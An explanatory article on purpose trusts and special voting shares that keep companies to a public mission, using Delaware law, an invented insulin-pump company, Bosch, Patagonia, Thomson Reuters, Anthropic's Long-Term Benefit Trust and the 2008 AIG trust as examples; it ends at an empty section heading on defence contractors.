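# Independent trustees who hold voting shares to keep a company to a public purpose

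## What it means for trustees to hold a company's voting shares

Some companies give trustees the power to choose their directors. The trustees take no share of the profits and must use that power for a stated public purpose. Two artificial intelligence companies have recently brought attention to this arrangement: Anthropic, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI, where a nonprofit appoints the directors of the business. The idea is older than either company. Governments have set up trusts to hold shares for public ends, and foundations control some large operating businesses in Denmark and Germany.

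### Shares, votes and the board

A company raises money by selling shares. An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on part of the profits. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and appoints the chief executive and the other officers who run it day to day. The company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets out which classes of shares it may issue and what rights each class carries.

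Shares usually carry both votes and a right to profits, but they don't have to. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions give each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and its *Stock and Dividends* provisions allow classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights. A company can therefore sell shares that carry a right to profits but little voting power, and issue another share that has votes but no right to profits. Most important for trustees, the Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions allow a charter to give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors by themselves.

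Trustees hold property and must use it for a beneficiary or a purpose rather than for themselves. In this design, the property is a company's voting shares. Trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care. Directors owe one too, to the company and its shareholders.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

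### An invented company

Larkfield is an invented company that makes insulin pumps. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the public benefit in its charter is safe pumps at a price patients can afford. Investors own all 100 million ordinary shares and are entitled to all the profits, so if Larkfield pays out $50 million in a year, each share receives 50 cents. Trustees hold one further share, the trust share, which pays nothing and carries only the right to elect three of Larkfield's five directors. The trustees own no ordinary shares. The investors elect the other two directors.

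The trustees' one vote can outweigh the investors' 100 million because the two classes of shares elect directors separately. An investor who bought every ordinary share would own all of Larkfield's profits but could choose only two directors. The board normally acts by a majority of the directors present, so the three directors the trustees elect can pass any ordinary resolution if they vote together. If one of the three resigns, the other two may fill the seat unless the charter says otherwise, and the vacancy does not give the investors another director.

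Suppose the trustees believe that Larkfield's chief executive is hiding pump failures, and the three directors they elected will not act. The trustees can vote the trust share to remove those directors and elect three others. Under the Delaware Code they need no particular reason, and only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. If Larkfield's directors served staggered terms, removal would require cause by default. The new directors can then dismiss the chief executive, by three votes to two if necessary, and appoint another. Anthropic's trust also acts through the board. It elects and removes a majority of the directors but, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported from the company's prospectus, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

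Larkfield's trustees cannot take a pump off the market, set its price, approve the budget or choose the company's strategy, because Delaware law leaves management to the board and the people it directs. They have no say over the two directors whom the investors elect. They also cannot treat their own three directors as employees, because those directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If one of them refused a trustee's order to halt sales, the trustees could only replace the director afterwards.

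This makes the power slow. Trustees who learn on Monday of a dangerous product due out on Tuesday can do very little with their votes. Most of their influence probably comes earlier, because directors know the trustees can replace them. A founder who wanted trustees to have a faster power, such as a veto over new products, could write it into the charter, since Delaware law allows a charter to transfer some of the board's powers to other people. Larkfield's charter contains no such provision.

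### The promise the design protects

A founder might give up control of the board to protect a promise about how the company will behave. Larkfield's founder promised patients that safety would come before profit. While she owns every share, she can keep that promise herself. But when she sells shares to build a factory, and later more to build a second, each sale gives votes to people who invested for a return. Eventually the investors elect the board, and her promise lasts only as long as they choose to honour it. A written safety policy does not help much, because managers who can adopt a policy can also withdraw it.

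Public benefit corporation (PBC) status helps somewhat by letting directors put patients first without losing a lawsuit over it. But one interviewee told TIME that it amounts to "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over a neglected mission. PBC status also doesn't determine who elects the directors who balance patients' interests against shareholders'.

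*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) presents a small model of a founder in this position. She sells her whole company, and a new board then chooses between a "clean" action and a "dirty" one that earns more but harms outsiders. Larkfield, for example, earns $80 million with thorough testing of its pumps. Without it, the company earns $100 million but does $50 million of harm to patients. Society is therefore better off with the testing, which yields a net benefit of $80 million rather than $50 million.

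In the model each person puts a weight on harm to others, written λ, which runs from 0 (no concern) to 1 (as much concern as for money of one's own). A person who feels responsible for the decision prefers testing if

80 > 100 − 50λ, that is, if λ > 0.4.

A founder with a λ of 0.5 therefore chooses testing, even though buyers will pay her only $80 million for the company instead of $100 million. The problem would not arise if the harm were only $20 million. A founder would then need a λ above 1 to choose testing, so nobody would, and it would be just as good to earn the extra money and give it to the patients. Milton Friedman's argument that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals holds in such cases, but it fails where the harm is larger than the profit and nobody can cheaply undo it later.

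Suppose next that most of Larkfield's shareholders also have a λ of 0.5. If they voted on it, they would keep the testing. But a bidder now offers $90 million for the company, or 90 cents a share, and plans to stop the testing. Each small shareholder can see that one decision to sell will not determine the outcome, so none of them feels responsible, and each takes the extra 10 cents. The bidder pays $90 million for a company that will earn $100 million. A board that wants to keep its seats may drop the testing before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, cites a further cause from their account: boards tend to believe that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so they behave this way even when there is no credible bidder.

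The trust share blocks the bid because a buyer of all 100 million ordinary shares would still face three directors elected by the trustees. If those three kept the testing, the buyer would have paid $90 million for $80 million of profit. The founder pays for this protection, because investors who understand the arrangement offer her $80 million at the start.

None of this proves that trustees are the best remedy. Hart and Zingales favour letting shareholders vote on company policy, because in their model shareholders would often choose well if asked. The business scholar Colin Mayer came closer to the trust share in his 2013 book *Firm Commitment*, which proposed a board of trustees to hold managers to a statement of purpose and shield them from the market. Bill Bratton, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought American corporate statutes were flexible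 enough for such a scheme but was less sure how a director's duty of loyalty would work on a board that took instructions from trustees.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that much of the pressure toward profit comes from outside shareholder votes, from employees who hold equity and large suppliers with a stake in future profits. A trust share does nothing about an engineering team that threatens to leave. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry instead that trustees may do too much, because they answer to nobody and their pay can't be tied to results when the purpose is open-ended. They may harm both the investors and the purpose. I think the takeover argument survives both objections only as an argument about votes, and it gives no assurance that the trustees will use the trust share well.

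### Whom the trustees serve

Two legal arrangements can put votes in a trustee's hands, and they differ in whom the trustee works for.

In a voting trust, shareholders hand over their votes for a period but keep the economic benefit of their shares. Suppose the owners of 60 million Larkfield shares want to vote as a bloc for five years. Under the Delaware Code, they sign a written agreement, transfer their shares to a voting trustee and deliver a copy of the agreement to the company, where any shareholder may inspect it. Larkfield cancels the old certificates and issues new ones to the trustee, who votes all 60 million shares on the agreed terms. The investors remain the beneficial owners and can still ask to see the company's books. The trustee must serve the investors and may not give up their returns for the sake of patients unless the agreement allows it.

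A purpose trust holds Larkfield's trust share. This kind of trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. For a long time the common law allowed such trusts only for charity, because ordinary trusts rely on beneficiaries to take a bad trustee to court. Most American states have since changed the rule by statute. Lawyers have used purpose trusts to pass on family and founder-owned businesses. The Oregon State Bar (2025) says the reason is that the people who make the business decisions do not gain directly when profits rise.

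Delaware law provides an "enforcer" to take the place of the missing plaintiff. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the founder can name a person to enforce the trust. If nobody named is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery (Delaware's business court) appoints someone. By default, a person with more than a general public interest in the purpose may also ask the court to appoint an enforcer. A patient who depends on a Larkfield pump might qualify, but someone who has only read about the company in a newspaper would not. The founder can prevent suits by others by giving one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

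So the choice of enforcer matters. If Larkfield's founder picks the investors as enforcers, they will have strong reason to sue trustees who cost the company money, but little reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable pump. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises this problem about Anthropic's trust, which the company and some of its shareholders can enforce.

### The four parts of the full design

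Larkfield has voting equity, in the form of the trust share, and a public purpose that binds the trustees. Its founder still has to decide how a trustee can lose the post and how long the arrangement lasts.

The full design allows trustees to be removed only for cause, meaning on stated grounds such as misconduct, incapacity or breach of duty. Nobody can dismiss Larkfield's trustees over a disagreement, although the trustees can dismiss the directors they elect for that reason. The other parts of the design would achieve little without this protection, because investors who could replace the trustees at will would indirectly control the trust share. The bidder from the earlier example could then gain control of that share by buying the company and replacing the trustees.

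The remaining part is an expiry date that can be renewed. Under Larkfield's charter, the trust share's special right might expire after 15 years (a sunset clause) unless a named body votes beforehand to continue it (a reauthorisation). The Delaware Code allows this, since a charter can make a share's voting power depend on outside events, including a decision by any person or body. An expiry date guards against an outdated purpose and complacent trustees, and gives impatient investors a date to wait for.

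Real companies often have only some of these parts, and they differ in how much conflict the trustees have to manage. Fried and Reiter point out that Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia all have controlling bodies with a mission but no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter judge that their controlling bodies' missions are close enough to investors' interests to rule out a severe conflict. They know of only three companies where people with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests could override those investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of those, only Anthropic let its shareholders remove such people by supermajority vote.

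## How votes are separated from ownership and placed in a trust

Larkfield's trustees can elect three directors because the company's charter created a share with that right and the founder put the share in a trust. Mistakes are possible at each step, and some could cause the trustees to lose their control.

### Writing the share into the charter

Section 151 of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*) lets the charter give the trust share the right to fill three board seats, but no dividends and no claim on the assets if the company closes. Some drafters leave the share a token financial claim. Anthropic's Class T share began with one, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, called "very small" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

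Votes can also depend on who holds the share. Under the charter of Bumble, a dating-app company, a share carries one vote, or ten if its holder is the founder or the investment firm Blackstone. A shareholder challenged this, and in 2023 Judge Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that state law permits it, according to Mondaq's *Are Disparate Voting Rights Based on the Identity of Holders Permitted*. Larkfield could use the same device to strip the trust share of its votes if the trustees sold it. Section 151 also allows a charter to let the company buy a share back whenever it chooses. Larkfield's founder should be more careful with this option, because a board that had turned against the trustees could use it to take the trust share away.

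The trustees' right to elect directors comes from Section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. The same section allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others. Trustees who elected only one of five directors would still control the board if that director had five votes and the other four had one each.

Larkfield's trustees rely on filling three of the board's five seats, but their directors could still be outvoted. If the charter does not fix the number of directors, the bylaws do, and anyone able to change the bylaws could add two seats for the ordinary shareholders to fill, leaving the trustees with three directors out of seven. The trustees' directors could also lose a vote through absence. By default, three directors make a quorum on a board of five, so if two of the trustees' directors miss a meeting, the investors' two can outvote the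 one who came.

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, protects the rights of the trustees' share when the charter is amended. To change the charter, Larkfield's board must adopt a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable, and a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. If the change would harm the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of one class, a majority of that class must also approve it. The trustees own the only share in their class, so they can block such a change. The founder may still want a way to act without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic's documents provide one through a supermajority vote of shareholders.

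The class vote does not always protect the trustees. A charter may let a majority of the company's voting stock increase the number of shares in a class without that class's consent. The version of section 242 in force since August 2026 still allows this. If Larkfield's charter applied such a clause to the trust share, shareholders could authorise ten more, and a compliant board could issue them to someone more sympathetic to the shareholders, leaving the trustees with one vote in eleven.

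The holders of a class may also disagree with the company about whether an amendment harms their rights. In 2022 Fox and Snap changed their charters to protect officers from some damages claims. Holders of non-voting shares sued, arguing that the change needed their separate approval. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in an opinion by its chief justice (Seitz, 2024). A similar dispute could arise over changes to the public benefit in Larkfield's charter, because that benefit is not obviously a right of the trust share. If the founder wants the trustees to have a say over such changes, she should include that right in the share's own terms.

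### Choosing a trust to hold the share

Under the Delaware Code, people who hold shares as fiduciaries may vote them. When several trustees hold a share together, the majority of those who vote decides, and if only one votes, that vote binds the others. One of Larkfield's trustees could therefore elect three directors if no other trustee voted. The trustees can set different rules in their trust agreement, but the default rules apply unless they give the company's secretary a copy.

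A voting trust works better for an alliance of investors than for a public purpose. It can last as long as the parties like, since Delaware has dropped its ten-year limit, and the trustee is liable only for personal wrongdoing. But someone has to persuade the existing shareholders to hand over their votes. If Larkfield later sells 50 million new shares, the buyers are outside the trust unless they choose to join. The parties can also rewrite the agreement, so it is a weak way to protect patients from them.

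With a purpose trust, Larkfield's founder needs no such cooperation from later investors, because the trust share is already in the company's charter when they buy their shares. Delaware law allows any purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", so the trust can pursue safe, affordable pumps even though the company also earns profits. The Uniform Trust Code, a model that many other states follow, limits such trusts to 21 years. The Oregon State Bar considers parts of the model a problem for businesses, and Oregon passed its own law on stewardship trusts in 2019.

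The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and also covers older trusts, strengthened the enforcer's role. By default, an enforcer now owes fiduciary duties and must consent in writing, or at least state no objection, before anyone modifies the trust. This matters because people can change a trust's purpose through the modification procedure in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter III. General Provisions*. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could refuse a change, so if Larkfield's enforcer resigns and nobody replaces her, the trust loses the outsider best placed to object. If the purpose becomes unlawful, the Court of Chancery redirects the trust share to something close to what the founder intended, rather than returning it to her, unless the trust document provides otherwise.

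A charitable trust has stronger public oversight. The Delaware Attorney General, for example, must receive notice before trustees close a small charitable trust because of its cost. But the trust's purpose must be charitable, and a company that sells pumps at a profit may not qualify. Federal law also taxes charitable bodies that own too much of a business. Delaware trustees must by default avoid this tax, and the trust document can remove that duty but not the tax. For a company like Larkfield, I think the purpose trust is clearly the best fit, provided the founder takes as much care over the enforcer as over the trustees.

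### A majority of the votes

Trustees who hold most of a company's votes have the broadest form of control. They can decide any matter that comes to a shareholder vote, without waiting for a triggering event.

Bosch, the German engineering group, had sales of €91 billion in 2025. According to Bosch (2026), a charitable foundation, Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns 94% of the capital, while a partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has 93% of the votes. ("Treuhand" is German for trusteeship.) Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that the foundation transferred the votes attached to its shares to the Industrietreuhand because a charity does not engage in business. The foundation relies on dividends, and provided €195 million for health, education and other causes in 2025.

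The founder's family has most of the remaining votes. In 2020, the family gave almost all of its 7.4% stake to two nonprofit bodies, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). The family kept 0.001% of the capital, which carries about 7% of the votes.

Bosch reports that Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, the managing partner of the Industrietreuhand, also chairs the company's supervisory board. The Industrietreuhand therefore doesn't oversee Bosch from outside, since one person leads both the main voter and the board that oversees management. Its task is to preserve the company's long-term existence and financial independence, which would give it good reason to fight a takeover but much less reason to stop a harmful but profitable product. The public benefit at Bosch comes mostly from how the foundation uses its dividends.

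Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, made a similar split in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all the non-voting stock to a nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective. The voting stock is 2% of the total, according to Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years*. Fortune (2022) put the value of the other 98% at around $3 billion. The trust approves board appointments and changes to the charter, including its statement of purpose. Fast Company Middle East reported that the trust can also dismiss the chief executive if the board fails to act, a more direct power than any Larkfield's trustees have.

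The weak point of Patagonia's trust is that family members and their closest advisers oversee it. The Collective receives only the profits that the company does not reinvest, and Fast Company Middle East suggested that "reinvestment" could one day mean large pay rises for executives. Patagonia's answer is that nobody gains by letting the company drift from its purpose, because the trust has no individual beneficiaries and can never sell its stock. These rules remove some of the financial temptation, but they do not help if the trustees fall out or lose interest.

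### Electing directors

Larkfield's trustees have this form of control through a single share, so selling more ordinary shares does not weaken it. They can use it only to appoint or remove directors.

This form fails when a decision goes to the shareholders as a whole, because the trust share has no vote. Once the board approves a merger, for example, the investors' 100 million shares decide the matter. Anthropic has a separate Class F share for such questions, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but the co-founders' company holds it.

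### A veto share

A veto share, often called a golden share, lets its holder block particular actions. Larkfield's charter could require the trustees' consent before the company sells its pump business, changes its public benefit or releases a pump that has failed a safety test. Trustees who learn of such a release the day before can block it at once, which they could not do with only the power to elect directors.

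But the trustees cannot use a veto to make the company do anything. If Larkfield quietly cuts its testing staff in half, the trustees may have no proposal to reject. Managers will also learn which decisions the list leaves out. They might describe a new pump as an update to an old one, and the trustees would have to argue about definitions. A longer list closes some of these gaps, but it draws the trustees into running the business, and investors will pay less for a company that outsiders can halt.

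The holder of a veto also has to be someone the public can trust. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) suggested that AI developers consider democratic oversight of how they develop and govern their systems. A proposal from 2023 would give such oversight a legal form by placing a veto share in a purpose trust run by a committee. A lottery would pick the members from the public, as courts pick jurors, or stakeholders would elect them. A lottery would make it hard for the company to pack the committee with friends, but the members would depend on others for technical advice. If stakeholders elected the members instead, the best-organised group would have an advantage.

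No company appears to have adopted the idea. Anthropic's trustees appoint their own successors, as Morley and colleagues described in 2023, and Patagonia relies on people close to its founder.

### A dormant share

A dormant share has few or no votes until a stated event occurs. Larkfield's charter could give the trust share no votes until a buyer whom the trustees had not approved acquired 30% of the ordinary shares. The trust share would then carry 100,000,001 votes, one more than all the ordinary shares together. Section 151 permits this as long as the charter clearly explains how the event changes the votes. Investors would run the company until then, and a hostile buyer would know in advance that buying the shares could not give it control.

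At Thomson Reuters, the news and information company, a separate body called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company holds a share of this general kind. Thomson Reuters (2024) described this single Founders Share as carrying "extraordinary voting power" to protect the Trust Principles, which commit the company to independence, integrity and freedom from bias. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, the Founders Share Company has between 14 and 18 trustees, who are selected by a nomination committee and meet at least twice a year. Stephen Toope, already a trustee, became chair in the handover that Thomson Reuters (2026) announced.

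The arrangement also depends on Woodbridge, the company's main shareholder. When Thomson acquired Reuters, Woodbridge agreed to vote in support of the Principles. As Thomson Reuters explains, it also agreed not to transfer its shares to anyone who had not made the same commitment, unless the trustees consented. If Woodbridge sells down to 35% or less, the Founders Share regains the rights it had at the old Reuters. An ownership filing hosted by Thomson Reuters shows a combined holding of 70.56% of the common shares, most of it Woodbridge's, so Woodbridge would have to sell roughly half of its stake to trigger this.

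Until then the Principles depend heavily on one shareholder's promise. A dormant share is also poor protection against slow decline, because only a purchase activates it, and a newsroom or a pump laboratory can lose a little of its budget every year without one. A patient buyer of Larkfield could also avoid activating the share by stopping at 29%.

The table compares the three companies, using 2026 figures for Bosch and 2022 figures for Patagonia. The Thomson Reuters percentages cover common shares only.

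| Company | Holder | Votes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | 93% | 0%, after rounding |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Stiftung | none | 94% |
| Bosch | Bosch family and its nonprofit company | 7% | 5% |
| Bosch | Bosch itself | none | 1% |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 100% | 2% |
| Patagonia | Holdfast Collective | none | 98% |
| Thomson Reuters | Woodbridge and associated holders | 70.56% | 70.56% |
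| Thomson Reuters | Founders Share Company | special votes to protect the Principles | one Founders Share |

### How control leaks away

Trustees can keep every right the charter gives them and still lose control of what the company does. Larkfield's board might sell its pump patents and factory to a rival for $90 million. The trust would keep its share and its three board seats, but the company would hold cash instead of a pump business. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders must approve a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. The trust share votes only on directors, leaving that decision to the investors, who may accept the price. If the board sells one product line at a time, it may never need their approval.

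A merger can eliminate the trust share, for example if Larkfield merges into a larger company whose charter has no such share. Section 242 gives a class a separate vote on charter amendments, but mergers follow a different procedure under other sections. A careful founder would therefore write into the charter that a merger requires the trustees' consent. Otherwise, the trustees must rely on their three directors to reject an offer that may be very good for shareholders, to whom those directors owe duties.

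Moving work to a subsidiary is less conspicuous. Larkfield could transfer its engineers to a new company, Larkfield Labs, and later sell 60% of that company to investors. The trustees would still elect most of the parent's board, but the parent would no longer control the laboratory. The trustees might also struggle to find out what the laboratory was doing. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder can inspect a subsidiary's records only if the parent already has them or could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary. If the parent would have to obtain them, an agreement with an outsider can block the request. A large group has many companies where these problems could arise. Bosch has about 500 subsidiaries and regional companies, and the Industrietreuhand holds 93% of the votes in the parent.

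Lenders can restrict trustees without owning any shares. If Larkfield borrows $200 million, the bank may insist on covenants, which are promises about how the company will act during the loan. One might require a minimum profit each year, and another might let the bank demand immediate repayment if a majority of the board changes within 12 months. The trustees could still replace their three directors, but doing so might bankrupt the company. They should at least refuse to pledge the trust share as security. In Delaware, the owner of a pledged share normally keeps its vote but can sign it over to the lender.

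A supplier who is also an investor may have the most influence. Suppose one chip maker owns 20% of Larkfield's ordinary shares and makes the only sensor that works in Larkfield's pumps. The chip maker wants faster growth, but the trustees' directors want another year of testing. It cannot outvote them, but it can deliver late, raise its price or serve a competitor first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes this kind of supplier pressure.

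Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules do little to reduce Larkfield's dependence on the chip maker for its sensor. If an executive of the chip maker sits on Larkfield's board, directors who have no stake in the supply contract can review the facts and approve it, which protects the board from a lawsuit over the conflict. A second supplier would help Larkfield's trustees more than another clause in the charter.

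## Trusts created to meet a government's purpose: AIG, defence contractors and railways

Governments have used trustees to vote a company's shares when the party that would normally own the shares should not vote them. In the rescue of the insurer AIG, that party was the government itself. In American defence contractors it is a foreign parent company, and in railway mergers it is a buyer that does not yet have permission to take control. These trustees have a narrower job than Larkfield's, and a public authority oversees them closely.

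### Who held AIG's votes

American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed in September 2008, after one of its units sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, agreed to lend it $85 billion. In return, AIG had to issue preferred stock carrying about 77.9% of the shareholder votes. The Treasury acquired rights to another 2%, so accounts of the rescue often give the government's stake as nearly 80%.

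The *June Oversight Report* (2010) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to watch over the rescue money, gives two reasons for putting the stock in a trust. The Treasury had no legal authority at the time to own it, and a central bank should not own and manage most of a very large financial company. The first reason weakened after Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008, and by November the Treasury was buying other AIG stock with TARP money. By the time the trustees were appointed in January 2009, the case for them rested mainly on the central bank's conflict of interest.

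The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) named three trustees, chosen in consultation with the Treasury: Jill Considine, Chester Feldberg and Douglas Foshee. For the first seven weeks, they had no stock to vote, as AIG did not issue the shares until 4 March. AIG operated in all 50 states and about 140 foreign jurisdictions, many with their own rules on who may control an insurer. According to Yale's New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections*, the trust paid $500,000 for the shares. The Oversight Panel put their market value at $18.2 billion in June 2010.

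The trust had a single beneficiary, the US Treasury, so it was not a purpose trust. The trustees were to vote in the Treasury's best interests and eventually sell the stock for as much as they could get. The agreement did not require them to make AIG a more responsible insurer, except to protect taxpayers' money.

### How independent the trustees were

The agreement gave the trustees "absolute discretion and control" over the stock, subject to its other terms, which limited that discretion. The trustees had to vote for four changes to AIG's charter. One raised the number of common shares AIG could issue from 5 billion to 19 billion, and another let the Treasury's newer preferred stock rank ahead of the trust's. The trustees needed the New York Fed's approval to sell the stock. They could not become AIG directors or run its daily business, and they could not elect anyone to the board who had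 been an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the past year.

The test for the trustees themselves was looser. It excluded current officers and employees of the New York Fed, the Treasury and AIG, and anyone with a close relative in such a post, but it allowed trustees to draw a Federal Reserve pension. Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years. Considine had recently finished six years on its board, and Foshee chaired the board of the Dallas Fed's Houston branch. They knew finance well, and their backgrounds are not evidence that any of them took instructions, but all three had held posts in the Federal Reserve System, whose conflict of interest the trust was supposed to solve.

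The three trustees decided by majority vote. If only two were available and the matter could not wait, those two could act together. If they disagreed, they had to follow the recommendation of most of AIG's independent directors, whom the trustees elected and were supposed to oversee.

Removal was also easier than it would be at Larkfield. The New York Fed could disqualify a trustee who was charged with a serious crime of dishonesty, even before a conviction, or whom it reasonably judged untrustworthy or neglectful of their duties. After consulting the New York Fed, the other two trustees could also remove a colleague "for any reason" if they agreed in good faith that this was best for the trust. A deep disagreement over policy might have met that test. The New York Fed also chose any replacement. It did so once, in February 2010, when it picked Peter Langerman, a fund manager, to succeed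 Foshee.

### What the trustees did with the board

In May 2009 the trustees told a House committee that they should not become "a shadow board", because good directors and managers would refuse to work under one (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009, *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust*). They had begun by studying how AIG's board and its committees worked and which skills the board's members lacked, and they were looking for new directors.

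The trustees also took up pay. In March 2009 AIG's financial products unit had paid $165 million in retention bonuses, causing public fury. The trustees wrote to the chief executive, Edward Liddy, asking him to produce a new pay programme for the whole company by the end of the year and to report to them at least quarterly. They could not cancel a bonus, but Liddy and the board knew that the trustees would vote at the next election of directors.

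By June 2010 the trustees had elected 11 of AIG's 13 directors, and the company had a new chief executive, general counsel and chief risk officer. These changes took little more than a year. How much of this was the trustees' own work is unclear, because the Oversight Panel describes the recruitment as a joint effort with the Federal Reserve and the Treasury.

The Treasury itself chose the other two directors in April 2010. It had gained that right because AIG had missed four quarters of dividends on the Treasury's separate preferred stock. The trust was meant to keep the government from voting on AIG's board, but it covered only one class of stock. A founder who writes a trust share into a charter should check what rights holders of the other classes have when the company is in trouble.

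### A lender with more influence than the majority shareholder

The New York Fed gave up the votes but remained AIG's largest lender. It kept about 25 people at the company, supported by outside bankers and lawyers, and sent observers to board meetings. AIG needed the Fed's approval, as its creditor, for major decisions that might reduce its ability to repay, and the Fed worked with management on strategy and pay. The trustees decided not to hire their own staff of analysts, at least at first, because of the cost. They relied largely on information from the New York Fed, the Treasury and AIG, although they said they applied their own judgment to it and hired advisers when they saw a need.

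A lender and a shareholder can want different things from the same company. The Oversight Panel's figures from June 2010 show how. AIG owed $144.7 billion to the government and private lenders, counting the Treasury's preferred stock as a debt. Asset sales already planned would bring in $54.8 billion. Everything else AIG owned therefore had to be worth more than

144.7 − 54.8 = $89.9 billion

before anything was left for common shareholders, whose position the trust shared. Analysts thought that AIG's two main American insurance groups would together fetch between $45 billion and $60 billion. A shareholder in that position gains by waiting and taking risks, since the stock may be worthless otherwise. A lender with good collateral would rather have a quick, safe sale.

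The agreement addressed this tension in a way that favoured the lender. It stated the New York Fed's view that repaying the New York Fed and the Treasury was consistent with maximising the value of the trust's stock. The agreement called this view nonbinding, but trustees who rejected it would have been disagreeing with the body that appointed them, supplied much of their information and controlled their legal defence if anyone sued.

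The Oversight Panel criticized the government's arrangements more than the trustees. It argued that relying so heavily on the Federal Reserve, which did not need Congress to approve its spending in advance, had reduced accountability and transparency to the public. It also thought the Treasury's and the Federal Reserve's positions gave them different attitudes to risk. Staff at both replied that they coordinated closely and that in practice their interests were completely aligned. The Panel conceded that the Federal Reserve had stepped in because no one else in government had the power to act.

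*Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, testimony to Congress published by the Mercatus Center, criticised the trustees' legal duties. Trustees were not liable for acts they did in good faith and reasonably believed to be "in or not opposed to the best interests of the Treasury", so long as they had no reason to think the acts unlawful. They could also keep business opportunities that might have suited AIG, and the trust would cover most of their legal costs. The testimony warned against copying these terms in later trusts. The terms have some justification, because the trustees earned $100,000 a year and few people would accept personal liability for a company that had received commitments of $182 billion in public money. But the opportunity clause is harder to defend, since it protected the trustees' other business interests without benefiting the Treasury.

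### How the AIG trust ended

The agreement required the trustees to dispose of the stock within a reasonable time after AIG had repaid the New York Fed and the Treasury no longer held TARP stock in AIG. In any case, the trust had to end no later than 21 years after the death of the last of the trustees' descendants who were alive in January 2009, a formula lawyers use to satisfy old rules against perpetual trusts. The Federal Reserve Board could also end the trust early by withdrawing the emergency authority on which it was based.

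The trust lasted two years. On 14 January 2011 AIG recapitalised and repaid the last of the New York Fed's loan. The trust's preferred stock became common stock, which went to the Treasury, leaving the trust with no shares. The Treasury, rather than the trustees, therefore decided when to sell to the public, and it sold its last AIG shares in December 2012.

### The trust Congress considered

Besides its stake in AIG, the government held shares in the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler. In September 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) recommended that the Treasury consider moving those shares to an independent trust, protected from political pressure. By then, members of both parties had proposed making such trusts compulsory.

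The first Senate version of their bill, summarised in Legilist's *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009* (2009), would have stopped all TARP spending until the Treasury transferred its equity in designated companies to a new limited liability company. Trustees would have managed that equity for US taxpayers. The President would have appointed three of them from outside government and could have removed them only for just cause, a stronger protection than AIG's trustees had.

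The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009) also set a stricter duty. Trustees owed taxpayers a duty to maximise the return on their investment, to the same extent as a company's directors owe duties to shareholders. This answered part of the complaint about the AIG agreement, but it left the trustees little room to consider anything other than financial return, such as whether a bank they controlled was lending enough during a recession.

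The trustees had to liquidate the trust "not later than December 24, 2011, unless" they reported to Congress that liquidation would not maximise the company's profitability and the taxpayers' return. In the first Senate version, that report was enough to extend the trust. This was a weak limit, because a shareholder can nearly always argue that the price will be better next year, and the trustees would be extending their own appointments. According to the Congressional Record, Bob Corker introduced a later Senate version with Mark Warner and two other senators. It made an extension depend on Congress as well as on the trustees' report.

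None of the versions became law. The first went to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2009 and never left it, according to LegiScan (2009). The House bill had 19 cosponsors, 16 of them Republicans, but ProPublica (2009) lists no major action after its introduction. It never came to a vote, so there is no official verdict on the idea. A trust probably came to seem less urgent because the Treasury had adopted principles under which it would stay out of daily management, vote only on core shareholder matters and sell as soon as practicable. In 2010 it was already selling its 7.7 billion shares in Citigroup, one of the banks that such a trust might have covered.

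The Treasury could adopt those principles much more easily than it could set up a trust, but it could also easily drop them. Trustees with a protected term would have mattered mainly if a later administration had wanted to use its shares for political ends.

### Foreign owners of defence contractors

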